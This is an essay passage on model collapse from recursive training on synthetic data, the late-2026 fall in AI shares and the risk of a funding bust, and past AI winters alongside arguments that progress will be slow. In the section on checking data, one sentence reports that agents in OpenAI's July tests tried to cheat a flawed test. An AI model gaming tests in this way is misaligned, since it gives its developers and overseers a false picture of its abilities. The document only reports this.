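The mathematics is easiest with a single quantity, such as height. Suppose people's heights follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a certain variance (a measure of spread). A researcher measures n people, fits a bell curve to their heights, and discards the measurements. She then draws n simulated heights from the fitted curve, fits a new curve to them, and keeps repeating these two steps.

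The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. This is slightly too small on average, because a sample's points lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. The expected variance shrinks by a factor of (1 − 1/n) each time, so after k generations it is

(1 − 1/n)ᵏ × the original variance.

With n = 100, about 37 per cent is left after 100 generations and less than 1 per cent after 500.

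The share of people near average height changes little at first, but very tall people almost disappear. At the start, about one person in 740 is more than three standard deviations above the mean. If the variance falls to 37 per cent of its original value and the mean stays the same, only about one in 2.8 million is still that tall.

Correcting the estimate by dividing by n − 1 doesn't prevent the collapse. The expected variance then stays constant, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the actual variance still goes to zero. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but equal percentage rises and falls don't cancel out. A rise of 10 per cent followed by a fall of 10 per cent leaves 99 per cent of the original. The variance therefore shrinks in most runs, while a few runs in which it grows keep the average up. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*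 (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) reports 25 simulated runs with n = 100, and the spread fell towards zero in all of them.

Words can disappear in the same way. If a word makes up one in 1,000 words of the original text and the model generates 1,000 words, there is a 37 per cent chance that the word won't appear. In this simple setting, no later model can then produce it. For a word ten times as common, the chance of disappearing is about one in 23,000. By Suresh and colleagues' formula, a word that occurs once in the original text has about a 16 per cent chance of surviving ten generations, and a word that occurs ten times has about an 82 per cent chance. Biologists use much the same mathematics for gene variants that die out by chance in small populations.

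The same results are reassuring about how fast collapse would happen, because the time it takes grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples. With a million samples instead of 100, the expected variance would take a million generations to fall to 37 per cent of its starting value. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that, if the simplest version of the theory holds, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse.

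That is too reassuring, since OPT-125m got noticeably worse within nine generations. Besides sampling error, a model may be too small to represent its data properly, or its training may be imperfect, and more data doesn't necessarily fix either problem.

### Adding data instead of replacing it

The height calculation discards all earlier data in each round, as did the main version of the *Nature* experiment. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when the developer keeps the earlier data.

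Researchers trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories. When each model learned only from its predecessor's stories, the error rose over the generations, and a tenth-generation story included the sentence "It was other." When they kept the old stories and added the new ones, the error stayed level or fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written TinyStories, so even the "real" data in this experiment was synthetic.

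Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a result for linear regression, which estimates how a number depends on several inputs. Let d be the number of inputs, T the number of examples in each batch and σ² the variance of the random noise in the answers. Each new model learns from answers that earlier models generated. If new data replace the old, the expected error after n generations is

σ²d ÷ (T − d − 1) × n.

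Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues had already proved this. If the new data join the old, the error is instead

σ²d ÷ (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The sum in brackets stays below π²/6, or about 1.64, no matter how many generations follow. By the nth generation, the newest batch makes up only 1/n of the data, so its noise moves the estimate 1/n as far, and the nth term in the sum is the square of that, 1/n².

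Here is the error compared with that of the first model. In the middle column, the developer discards the old data but generates a larger synthetic dataset each time:

| Generation | Replace the data | Replace with ever more synthetic data | Add to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

A larger pile of synthetic text therefore slows the growth in error but does not stop it. The old data make the difference.

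Even a bounded error can be large. In the linear case, the later models end up as much as 64 per cent worse than the first. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that a model trained on the growing mixture of real and generated data does worse than one trained on real data alone. In Gerstgrasser's experiment with pictures of faces, the error kept rising slowly even when the old pictures stayed in the dataset, and details such as glasses disappeared.

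Adding data is much closer to what developers do. Finishing a model doesn't remove existing text from the web, and the leading developers already have copies of text from before ChatGPT. Their datasets have also grown. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. It's not an exact match, because developers train on a subset of the available text. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the error seems to stabilise in that case too, but as of early 2025 nobody had proved it.

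### Eight definitions of collapse

Some of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. One includes any increase in error, while another requires the error to grow without limit. Others concern the loss of variety or of rare cases.

In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that adding data avoids collapse. Schaeffer helped write both the rebuttal and the review, so he is not neutral, but *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) agrees that the field has no general definition of model collapse.

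The definition of model collapse matters commercially. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Dohmatob's group holds that synthetic data causes a "critical degradation" unless its share of the training data shrinks towards zero. That can be true even if Gerstgrasser is right that the error stays bounded. A small permanent loss in quality would matter a great deal to a developer that spends billions of dollars on a slightly better model, though its customers might never notice.

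Later theoretical work mostly suggests that collapse is avoidable. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero. It also constructs artificial cases that break those assumptions, where collapse can happen arbitrarily quickly.

Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi found in *Lost in Retraining* (2025) that a single outside data point may be enough to prevent collapse in some simple statistical models. For example, a word cannot vanish completely from the training data if one real example of it stays in every dataset. But that example does not keep other words from vanishing, and a language model is far more complicated than the models in the proof.

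Because developers all collect text from the same web, their models also learn from one another. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies such networks mathematically and finds that a model can learn entirely from synthetic data without collapsing if the model that supplies the data draws only on stable sources, but collapses if unstable sources contaminate its data.

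### Checking the data before training

In most of these experiments, the researchers trained each model on everything the previous one produced. Developers can instead select which outputs to use. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports that selecting training images by entropy, a measure of variety, made collapse milder in image generators and improved their pictures.

In mathematics and programming, developers can go further and check whether an answer is correct. They have a model write many solutions to a problem, test each one, and train on those that pass. The test adds information that the model's output lacked, so a model can improve by training on its own work instead of degrading. This works less well for essays or legal advice, which no program can reliably grade, and a bad test can reward cheating, which the agents in OpenAI's July tests tried. Even with correct answers,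 the next model may lose unusual methods if every solution that passes uses the same one.

Researchers now deliberately train models on synthetic data. *It's All Training* (2026) proposes training language models entirely on it. This need not cause collapse, because training once on a good model's output is different from training each new model on the previous one's output for ten generations. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes real human data as the standard protection against collapse. It cites experiments in which repeated training on purely synthetic data brought diminishing and eventually negative returns, and others in which relying on only a few synthetic sources made models more fragile.

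### How much of the web AI has written

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran a detection program on a random sample of 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship on 10 per cent of them. A few of these are probably false alarms, because the program also flagged about 1 per cent of .com pages from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The measured share is much lower than a 2022 Europol report forecast. That report estimated that AI would generate 90 per cent of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

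More than a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI. That figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code. Pew Research Center, where Bestvater works, puts these at 10 to 15 per cent of all pages and does not consider them a random subset. But Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) used a different method in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* and got a similar result, estimating that AI had written or helped write about 35 per cent of new websites by mid-2025.

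Graphite, a company that helps websites rank higher in search engines, counted only articles and found that about half of new ones were mainly AI-written. That share has barely changed since early 2025 and was 49.9 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. Estimates also depend on how pages that mix human and AI text are classified. ITPro's *What is model collapse and why is it a risk* cites a 2025 study of 900,000 pages in which 2.5 per cent were purely AI text and 71.7 per cent were a mixture.

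If Graphite is right that people still write about as many new articles as AI does, developers have better conditions than those in Gerstgrasser's language experiments, which added no new real data after the first generation.

Dolezal and colleagues found one early symptom of collapse. AI websites were 33 per cent more similar to one another in meaning than other websites were. But the websites in both groups still differed enormously, with similarity scores of 0.070 for AI websites and 0.053 for the others on a scale where identical texts score 1. The study found no significant fall in factual accuracy as AI text spread.

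### The prediction and the record

AI text has been spreading across the web since late 2022, and frontier models have kept improving over that time. As recently as December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded against AISI's Zero Energy network. This is evidence against the prediction that AI text would soon make new models useless.

The improvement doesn't prove that AI text is harmless. More computing power and better training could be hiding some damage, and the tests measure skills like hacking and programming, where developers can check synthetic data. A model could do better on these tests while knowing less about a small language or a rare disease. Schaeffer and colleagues expect some loss of rare material but can't say how much. Outsiders will struggle to find out, because developers rarely publish what is in their training data.

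Even a severe collapse would not break the models already in use, because a finished model does not change when the web gets worse. A developer whose next model turned out worse could keep selling the old one and train another on older data. The old model's knowledge would gradually go out of date. Chatbots can partly make up for this by searching the web, but their searches would also turn up AI-generated text. Gulf News' *How AI cannibalism could affect ChatGPT and other AI tools* mentions complaints that AI search tools return figures that only loosely resemble those in companies' financial filings. A developer can deal with bad search results by choosing better sources, without retraining the model.

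Shumailov and colleagues expect developers that collected their text before AI-generated text filled the web to have a "first mover advantage" over new companies. Severe pollution of training data would therefore be more likely to leave the market to a few large developers than to end it.

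## The fall in AI shares in late 2026 and the prospect of a bust

Developers can keep improving their models only while someone pays for the chips and data centres. In November 2026 many of the people paying became alarmed. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to train and run AI models, lost nearly half its stock market value from its October peak, and some smaller companies lost a larger share of theirs.

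A fall in share prices does not itself shut down any AI models, but it can lead to a bust if companies then struggle to raise money and cancel their plans, and their suppliers lose business as a result.

### From the October peak to December

Nvidia and the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, reached records on 6 October. AI shares then fell several times, and *Economic view* (Labia, 2026) counted the early November fall as the third in recent weeks. Investors worried that companies were spending too much on data centres. *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year* (The New Indian Express) reported that they also disliked the midterm election results, because several winning candidates wanted to slow data-centre construction.

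On 12 November Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia and had run it for 33 years, resigned after revelations about his extramarital affairs. American officials accuse one of the women of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang has said he doesn't believe that she was a spy or that he gave her confidential information. Nvidia's board said it did not intend to take him back, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

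The worst day was Friday 20 November, when Nvidia's shares fell 14 per cent. Reuters had reported that American regulators were looking into the company's accounting, according to NDTV Profit's *Nasdaq 100 Has Worst Week Since 2020 On AI Drama*. Phillips (2026), in *Nvidia Stock Just Lost $900 Billion in Its Worst Week Since 2008*, put the week's loss at 23 per cent, the largest one-week loss of market value on record. The Israeli newspaper Globes calculated that the shares had fallen about 46 per cent in seven weeks.

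Here is how the wider market closed on four Fridays:

| Date | S&P 500 | Change in a week | Nasdaq Composite | Change in a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 November | 7,561.67 | +2.5% | 25,136.27 | |
| 20 November | 6,910.39 | −8.6% | 22,617.73 | −10.0% |
| 27 November | 7,297.49 | +5.6% | 24,129.50 | +6.7% |
| 4 December | 7,297.07 | 0.0% | 24,186.78 | +0.2% |

The Nasdaq Composite fell further than the S&P 500 because it contains more technology companies. It lost 10 per cent in the week to 20 November, based on the closing levels in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026) and La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 11/20/2026* (2026). Fakti.bg (2026) gave the weekly loss as 5.3 per cent, but that was Friday's loss alone.

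On Monday 23 November Nvidia's board reversed itself and voted unanimously to reinstate Huang. It said that information from the American government had left it confident that he posed no risk to national security (Stanciuc, *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*, 2026). The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia, vows to be 'a better CEO'* (2026) reports that Nvidia's shares rose 31.5 per cent that day. A share that had fallen from $100 to $54 would rise only to $71 with that gain, and would need to gain 85 per cent to return to $100.

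On 1 December Nvidia's shares were still about 34 per cent below their record close, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). Three days later they fell another 7.8 per cent after a report that the company would probably file its quarterly accounts late. A Financial Times headline listed in finanzen.at's *Stock Market Midday, Dec. 4* (2026) said the company had found "material weaknesses" in its controls over financial reporting.

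The companies that buy Nvidia's chips and rent them out, often called neoclouds, did worse than Nvidia. In the three months to 20 November, Iren lost about 72 per cent of its value, Nebius 63 per cent and CoreWeave 56 per cent. All three fell by more than 11 per cent on 4 December, after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets for the quarter, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026).

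No AI accident caused the fall in AI shares. The computer outages of the same month even helped some technology shares, as they led one fund manager to favour cybersecurity companies. A company's share price is also a poor measure of demand for AI when it rises by nearly a third in a day because a former boss has returned.

### Anthropic sells its shares

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 18 November, at $83 each. They opened the next day at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, counting all the shares it may have to issue, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). The shares fell 8.5 per cent in the sell-off on Friday 20 November and briefly dropped below $83 the following week, but by 1 December they had risen to $110.76.

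The sale was the largest ever. Anthropic (2026) reported that it covered 1.127 billion shares, or about $93.5 billion, and that other companies bought a further $26 billion privately. Investors who thought AI was finished would probably not have invested so much in the same week that Nvidia set a record for losses. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, gives one reason for their interest, which is that Anthropic's revenue rose from $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $33.2 billion in the same period of 2026.

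But Anthropic has signed leases and other deals worth $900 billion for computing power and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic closes first day at $97.17 after record $1.5 trillion IPO*. The share sale would cover the first year's payments but only about an eighth of the total. Anthropic still makes a loss under standard accounting rules, so it must keep growing very fast or raise more money. OpenAI postponed its share sale until 2027.

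### How a bust would spread

Until recently the biggest technology companies could pay for their data centres out of the cash their businesses produced. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $202 billion on property and equipment, according to Globes. That was more than twice as much as a year earlier and $26 billion more than the cash their operations brought in. They had to cover the difference with savings, borrowing or new shares.

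These four can borrow easily, but the neoclouds can't, because they must buy chips and build data centres before their customers pay them. CoreWeave has contracts worth more than $130 billion but owes more than $66 billion in debt and leases. *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (Minevich, 2026) reports that the yield on some of its bonds passed 16 per cent in October. Lenders demand such yields when they seriously doubt they will be repaid. Minevich also cites a Reuters figure of nearly 63 per cent for the chance that CoreWeave will default within five years. Such figures usually come from market prices, which include a reward for taking the risk, so the true chance is probably lower.

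Nvidia has kept some of its customers going by investing in them or guaranteeing their bills. It has guaranteed up to $105 billion in lease payments on an Ohio data-centre campus for OpenAI and agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold computing capacity through 2032. It also bought private shares in Anthropic, as did Google and the chip designer AMD, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*.

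Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a start-up, and the start-up spends all of it on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia then reports $10 billion in sales that it paid for itself. This is a good investment if the start-up succeeds, but if it fails, Nvidia loses both the $10 billion and a customer. Critics call this circular financing. Huang has replied that Nvidia is financing genuine demand, and he could be right in many cases, but outsiders will find it hard to tell which sales would have happened anyway.

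Lenders are nervous about the chips. A data centre's building can last for decades, but Nvidia releases a faster generation of chips almost every year, which reduces the rent that owners can charge for the old ones. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments. Some neoclouds have used their chips as security for loans. If the price of used chips dropped, a lender could refuse to renew a loan just as the borrower's rental income was falling.

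Companies in trouble would then cancel orders. Nvidia would be badly exposed because it has promised to buy $390 billion worth of components and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). It must pay $203 billion of this in its next financial year. It would owe that money even if it lost its customers, unless its suppliers agreed to release it. The suppliers, which include makers of memory chips, would also lose orders, and falling share prices would make it harder for everyone to raise cash.

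In a 2026 review summarised by Globes, the European Central Bank pointed to more than $4 trillion in commitments that do not appear on the technology giants' balance sheets. These are promises of future payments rather than loans, so the companies have not yet spent the money, but they may be unable to get out of paying it. The bank also compared the rapid move to borrowing with the dot-com and subprime mortgage bubbles, and warned that the effects could spill over into the euro area's financial system.

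Just before the November fall, the International Monetary Fund warned about hedge funds, investment funds that often buy shares with borrowed money. When prices fall, their lenders can demand more collateral, and the funds then have to sell whatever they can, including shares they would rather keep. If many funds own the same AI shares, each sale pushes down the price for the others. Nobody has shown that such selling was the main cause of the fall.

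### A cost of $145 billion a year

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much AI has to earn. In the spring of 2026, the Financial Times counted about $725 billion in planned capital spending for the year by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets, here mostly chips, data centres and power supply. Accountants spread the cost over the years in which a company expects to use the assets. Over five years, that gives

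$725 billion ÷ 5 = $145 billion a year.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). At that rate it would take in about $68 billion a year. OpenAI does not publish full accounts, but if its revenue matched Anthropic's, the two companies would together take in about $136 billion a year. That is less than the yearly cost of what four other companies planned to build in 2026 alone.

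The comparison is unfair to the four companies in some ways. They use many of their new chips for advertising, search and ordinary cloud services, and they rent computing power to thousands of businesses besides Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon's figure also includes warehouses. AI revenue is also growing quickly. Anthropic's rose 47 per cent in one quarter, and if that rate continued for two more quarters, Anthropic alone would be taking in more than $145 billion a year.

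The calculation is too favourable in other ways. The $145 billion covers only one year's building. If the four companies spent $725 billion every year, their annual write-offs would reach $725 billion by the fifth year. The calculation also leaves out electricity, staff and interest. Only part of a developer's revenue reaches the owners of data centres. In the nine months when Anthropic took in $33 billion, it spent roughly $14 billion on infrastructure and computing.

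Fakti.bg, citing Axios, reports estimates that technology companies could invest up to $7 trillion in infrastructure by 2030 and earn up to $3.6 trillion in revenue from it. Some of that infrastructure will keep earning revenue after 2030, so a shortfall at that date would not prove that the investment was a mistake. But chips that have reached the end of their useful lives by then won't earn much more.

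### What usually follows a doubling

Eugene Fama, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, has long doubted that anyone can reliably spot a bubble before it bursts. Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You tested his view in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019). They searched American share prices from 1926 to 2014 for industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40 per cent within the next two years.

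They found 40 such run-ups, and 21 of them ended in a crash. Crashes were more likely after bigger rises. When an industry had beaten the market by 150 percentage points, the chance was about 80 per cent. But Fama was right that average returns after a run-up were not unusually low, because the industries that kept rising made up for those that crashed. Prices also usually kept rising for several months before a crash. An investor who sold at the first sign of a bubble would often have missed large gains.

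The study also found that a crash was more likely when, among other signs, prices were volatile, the rise was speeding up and companies were issuing a lot of new shares. All three fit AI in 2026 fairly well, and the two largest share sales on record, by SpaceX and Anthropic, took place that year. Forty cases is a small sample, though, and several of them came from the same few booms.

AI chip shares may already have crashed by this definition. Fakti.bg, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported that the semiconductor sector had doubled and then fallen by 43 per cent. James Mackintosh of the Journal called this a "mini-bubble" in data centres and their suppliers that had already burst, but could not tell whether a larger AI bubble was bursting too. A widely used index of chip shares was still up 32 per cent for the year on 4 December.

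### The case that demand is real

Demand for Nvidia's products remained strong. The company reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, 103 per cent more than a year earlier, and its sales to data centres grew by 110 per cent. It forecast revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, give or take 3 per cent, not counting any sales of data-centre chips to China.

Nvidia's forecast is a little less impressive than it looks because, as Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka rüzgarı sürüyor* (2026) noted, the next quarter includes an extra week. Revenue was about $8.9 billion a week in the 13 weeks to October, and the forecast works out at about $9.3 billion a week over 14 weeks. That is an increase of only 4 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in the quarter before. The slowdown may not mean much, since companies often forecast cautiously so that they can beat the forecast,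 but weekly revenue would be the first thing to check in the next results.

Nvidia's sales are growing fastest among a group of customers that includes the neoclouds, smaller AI cloud companies that have the weakest finances and get the most help from Nvidia. Sales to this group, which also includes industrial companies and other businesses, rose 195 per cent in a year, while sales to the largest cloud companies rose 71 per cent.

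Two Israeli analysts who spoke to Globes saw no collapse in demand for AI. One of them, at the investment bank Oppenheimer, thought share prices no longer reflected business results. He pointed out that Nvidia's shares cost only about 8.5 times its expected yearly profit per share, which is very cheap for a company that is doubling its sales. The other, a former chief economist of Israel's securities regulator, thought it very hard to call such a price a bubble, but he welcomed the fall as a healthy reassessment of the risks. Both said that telecoms companies in the 1990s had built networks nobody needed, whereas customers today want more computing power than they can get.

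I don't find the low price very reassuring, because it depends on profits that Nvidia has yet to make. If its customers cancelled half their orders, the same shares would look expensive. The shortage is better evidence, but it shows what customers want now, and data centres take years to build.

Anthropic's revenue is the best evidence of real demand, because it comes from people and companies that use AI rather than from those building the infrastructure for it. Some of these customers are start-ups spending investors' money, so a bust would reduce this revenue too. Still, Anthropic probably could not have multiplied its sales by 13 in a year if very few people found its product useful.

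### What a bust would end

The dot-com crash is the obvious comparison. In the late 1990s, investors put large sums into internet companies and the cables that connected them. The Nasdaq Composite then fell 78 per cent between March 2000 and October 2002, and did not regain its peak until 2015. Online shops closed, and large telecoms companies such as WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt.

The crash destroyed a great deal of investment but hardly slowed the internet's deployment. In Pew Research Center's surveys, the share of American adults online rose from 52 per cent in 2000 to 68 per cent in 2005. The bankrupt companies' cables were still in the ground, and their new owners had bought them for so little that they could afford to sell capacity cheaply.

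The same thing could happen to AI data centres, because the money already spent on them is gone whether or not anyone uses them. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion to build and lasts five years. It earns $1 billion a year from renting out its chips and costs $500 million a year to run. Its owner has to write off $2 billion a year and so loses $1.5 billion a year, which may bankrupt it. But whoever takes over the data centre would keep renting out the chips, perhaps at a lower price, because it still brings in $500 million a year more than it costs to run.

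A finished model is worth keeping for similar reasons. If a developer went bankrupt, its creditors would want to sell the model and its customers to someone who could keep the service going. Many companies would bid for ChatGPT. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet have large profits from other businesses, so they could keep selling AI services if the neoclouds and even OpenAI failed.

AI differs from the internet of 2000 in two ways that would make a bust more painful for its users. First, fibre-optic cable lasts for decades, but chips bought in 2026 may be barely worth running by the early 2030s, so the cheap capacity left by a bust would not last nearly as long. Second, each answer from a chatbot uses chips and electricity. Most of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, so a new owner without patient investors might limit free use or charge for it. Many people would then use AI less or give it up.

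A bust would affect the development of new frontier models most. Training them takes larger and larger data centres, and few lenders would finance one after a wave of defaults. Progress could slow sharply while customers kept using existing models, much as Americans kept using nuclear power for decades after utilities stopped ordering reactors.

A bust might not peak until after 2028. Minevich expects a wave of distressed and underused data-centre projects between 2028 and 2031. To halt deployment across the industry by the end of 2028, a bust would have to come sooner than Minevich expects and be so severe that customers would no longer pay even the running costs of the models they already use.

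## AI winters and the case for slow progress

Investors can also abandon AI because it fails to do what researchers promised. An AI winter is a sharp fall in funding and interest after such a disappointment. Popular histories list two, one in the 1970s and another that began in the late 1980s. Both hurt AI research badly, but very few people outside the field lost anything they were using.

### The Lighthill report

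By 1972 Britain's Science Research Council was receiving so many requests for AI grants that it asked an outsider to assess the field. James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, spent two months reading and talking to researchers. In the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), he accepted the case for practical automation, such as machines that read printed characters, and for computer models of the brain. He was much more critical of the work, then largely robot building, that was supposed to join the two into a single science of intelligence.

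One of his objections was the combinatorial explosion. Programs often solved a problem by searching through possible sequences of steps. If each step offers ten choices, there are a million sequences of six steps and a trillion of twelve. A computer a thousand times faster can therefore look only three steps further ahead. Researchers avoided this by working on tiny artificial worlds. The most famous program of the period, SHRDLU, discussed and moved blocks on a simulated table. Its creator later said that he had carefully scripted its best-known conversation and that the program had never worked reliably, according to Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*.

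The British government stopped funding AI at most universities, and confidence in the field took almost a decade to recover. The historian Thomas Haigh doubts that Lighthill's review was the real cause. He writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the council had commissioned the review to justify cutting off one controversial laboratory in Edinburgh.

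American laboratories lost funding for other reasons. The government had largely stopped paying for machine translation after a damning expert report in 1966. In 1973 Congress, worried about military influence over universities, barred the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, from funding work without a direct military use. The agency had reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at two universities, so the rule affected the best-known researchers most.

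Haigh argues that these researchers later shaped accounts of the field's history and made their own troubles look like a general winter. Membership of the main professional group for AI nearly tripled between 1973 and mid-1978, from 1,241 to 3,500. Membership is a better measure of interest than of funding, and a society can keep growing while a few big contracts disappear. Still, this growth makes it hard to call those years a winter for the whole field.

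### Expert systems and Lisp machines

Even Haigh accepts that the slump of the late 1980s was a real winter. It followed a boom in expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist by applying hundreds of if-then rules. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist, wrote down rules, tried them on test cases, and returned to the specialist whenever the program got one wrong. The computer maker DEC used an expert system, XCON, to turn customers' orders into lists of parts. XCON began with 480 rules, and DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year.

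*Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) reports that companies were investing about $1 billion a year in expert systems by 1985. Japan had started a large government programme, and DARPA had promised Congress self-driving military vehicles. In 1984 Drew McDermott, a Yale professor, warned a conference that such high expectations could end in disaster. Some of his colleagues already called the worst case "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war.

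Expert systems gave unreliable answers to problems even slightly outside their rules. They could not learn, so people had to keep rewriting the rules as the world changed. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, and few other companies could afford that. Senator adds that many of the programs automated only a small part of a job. A program that diagnosed diseases did little to raise a doctor's productivity, because doctors spend most of their time on other work.

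Many expert systems ran on Lisp machines, expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI research. Manufacturers had built only about 7,000 of these machines by 1988. Companies such as Sun sold far more general-purpose workstations, which were cheaper and by 1987 could run Lisp just as well. The market for Lisp machines, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed within a year.

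DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing money towards high-speed numerical calculation. Haigh thinks the slump lasted two decades. By 2010, English-language texts mentioned AI less than a third as often as at the peak. He cautions that the slump may have been limited to Britain and the United States, since AI funding in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

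Some of the technology survived. Oracle and other database companies built rule processing into their products, where few users would have thought of it as AI. DARPA's work on self-driving at Carnegie Mellon University helped later developers. The cheap computers that replaced Lisp machines gave researchers enough power to run neural networks, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*.

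An AI winter that began in 2027 would probably be easier on users than earlier ones were. Expert systems got worse as soon as their owners stopped paying people to update the rules, but a language model would keep working much as before. AI also has hundreds of millions of users now, while in the 1970s it depended on a handful of government sponsors.

### AI as a normal technology

Progress can also be slow without a winter. The best-known argument for this is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and to take decades to do so.

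*AI as Normal Technology* divides technological change into invention, which produces new methods; innovation, which turns them into products; and diffusion, in which people adopt those products and reorganise their lives and work. Narayanan's slides for the paper use programming as an example. Language models are the invention, and AI code editors are the product. Some people have begun to use these editors to make simple apps for themselves. The last stage, which has hardly started, would be everyone having software made just for them.

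Invention, product development and diffusion each have their own speed limit. A laboratory can invent as fast as it can run experiments. Turning a model into a product takes longer, because the product has to work reliably in a real job, and a test score doesn't show whether it will. Diffusion is usually slowest. Factories had electric motors for decades before productivity rose much, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around the motors.

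The case for human control depends on AI being adopted slowly. If a hospital hands over decisions to AI gradually, it can limit what the system can access, monitor it and keep someone on duty who can overrule it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of supervision to make up more and more of human work. They would rather help society withstand accidents than try to stop the technology from spreading.

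Critics replied that these limits would not hold for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or surpasses human thinking. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in a May 2025 post, *AGI is not a milestone*, that no threshold of capability would bring sudden effects. In a guide to their ideas that September, they explained that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Two months later they published a list of points on which they agreed with several of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. Both sides accepted that a strong enough AGI would not be a normal technology if companies deployed it soon. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether anyone will build one soon.

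*AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects may be gradual at first and still speed up later. This is logically sound. AI now writes much of the code its developers use, whereas electric motors never helped design better motors. But the objection needs evidence that this help is speeding up progress, and that evidence was still mixed in late 2026.

### Ord's and LeCun's doubts

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument could hold even if models kept improving fast. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects the models themselves to improve more slowly. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he said that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much computing power. If the error falls as a power of the computing power C, then

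error ∝ C^(−a), with 1,000,000^a = 2, so a ≈ 0.05.

Ten times as much computing power therefore reduces the error by only about 11 per cent.

This sounds worse than it is, because the error is in predicting text, and small improvements in prediction can make a model far more useful. On the code sample that OpenAI's chief scientist described in November, the comparable figure fell by just 8 per cent between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

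Developers now also rely on reinforcement learning and on letting models work longer on each question. Ord thinks the cost of these methods rises too steeply for the recent pace to last. In a February 2026 comment on *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He also warned that reinforcement learning works only on tasks with checkable answers, so test scores exaggerate progress on everything else.

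*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that models would keep improving even if investment grew only as fast as the economy. Each year, better algorithms have the same effect as multiplying computing power by about three, and better hardware multiplies it by 1.4. Together they amount to a tenfold increase every 1.6 years. By Ord's formula, the error would then halve in about ten years. Progress would clearly slow, but investors and customers would still see better models every year.

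A funding bust would slow AI progress more directly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that if the growth rate of computing power halved, the growth rate of AI's time horizon would halve too. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in two years, but at half that growth rate it would grow eightfold. The estimate is rough because the researchers checked part of their theory on two families of older open-weight models.

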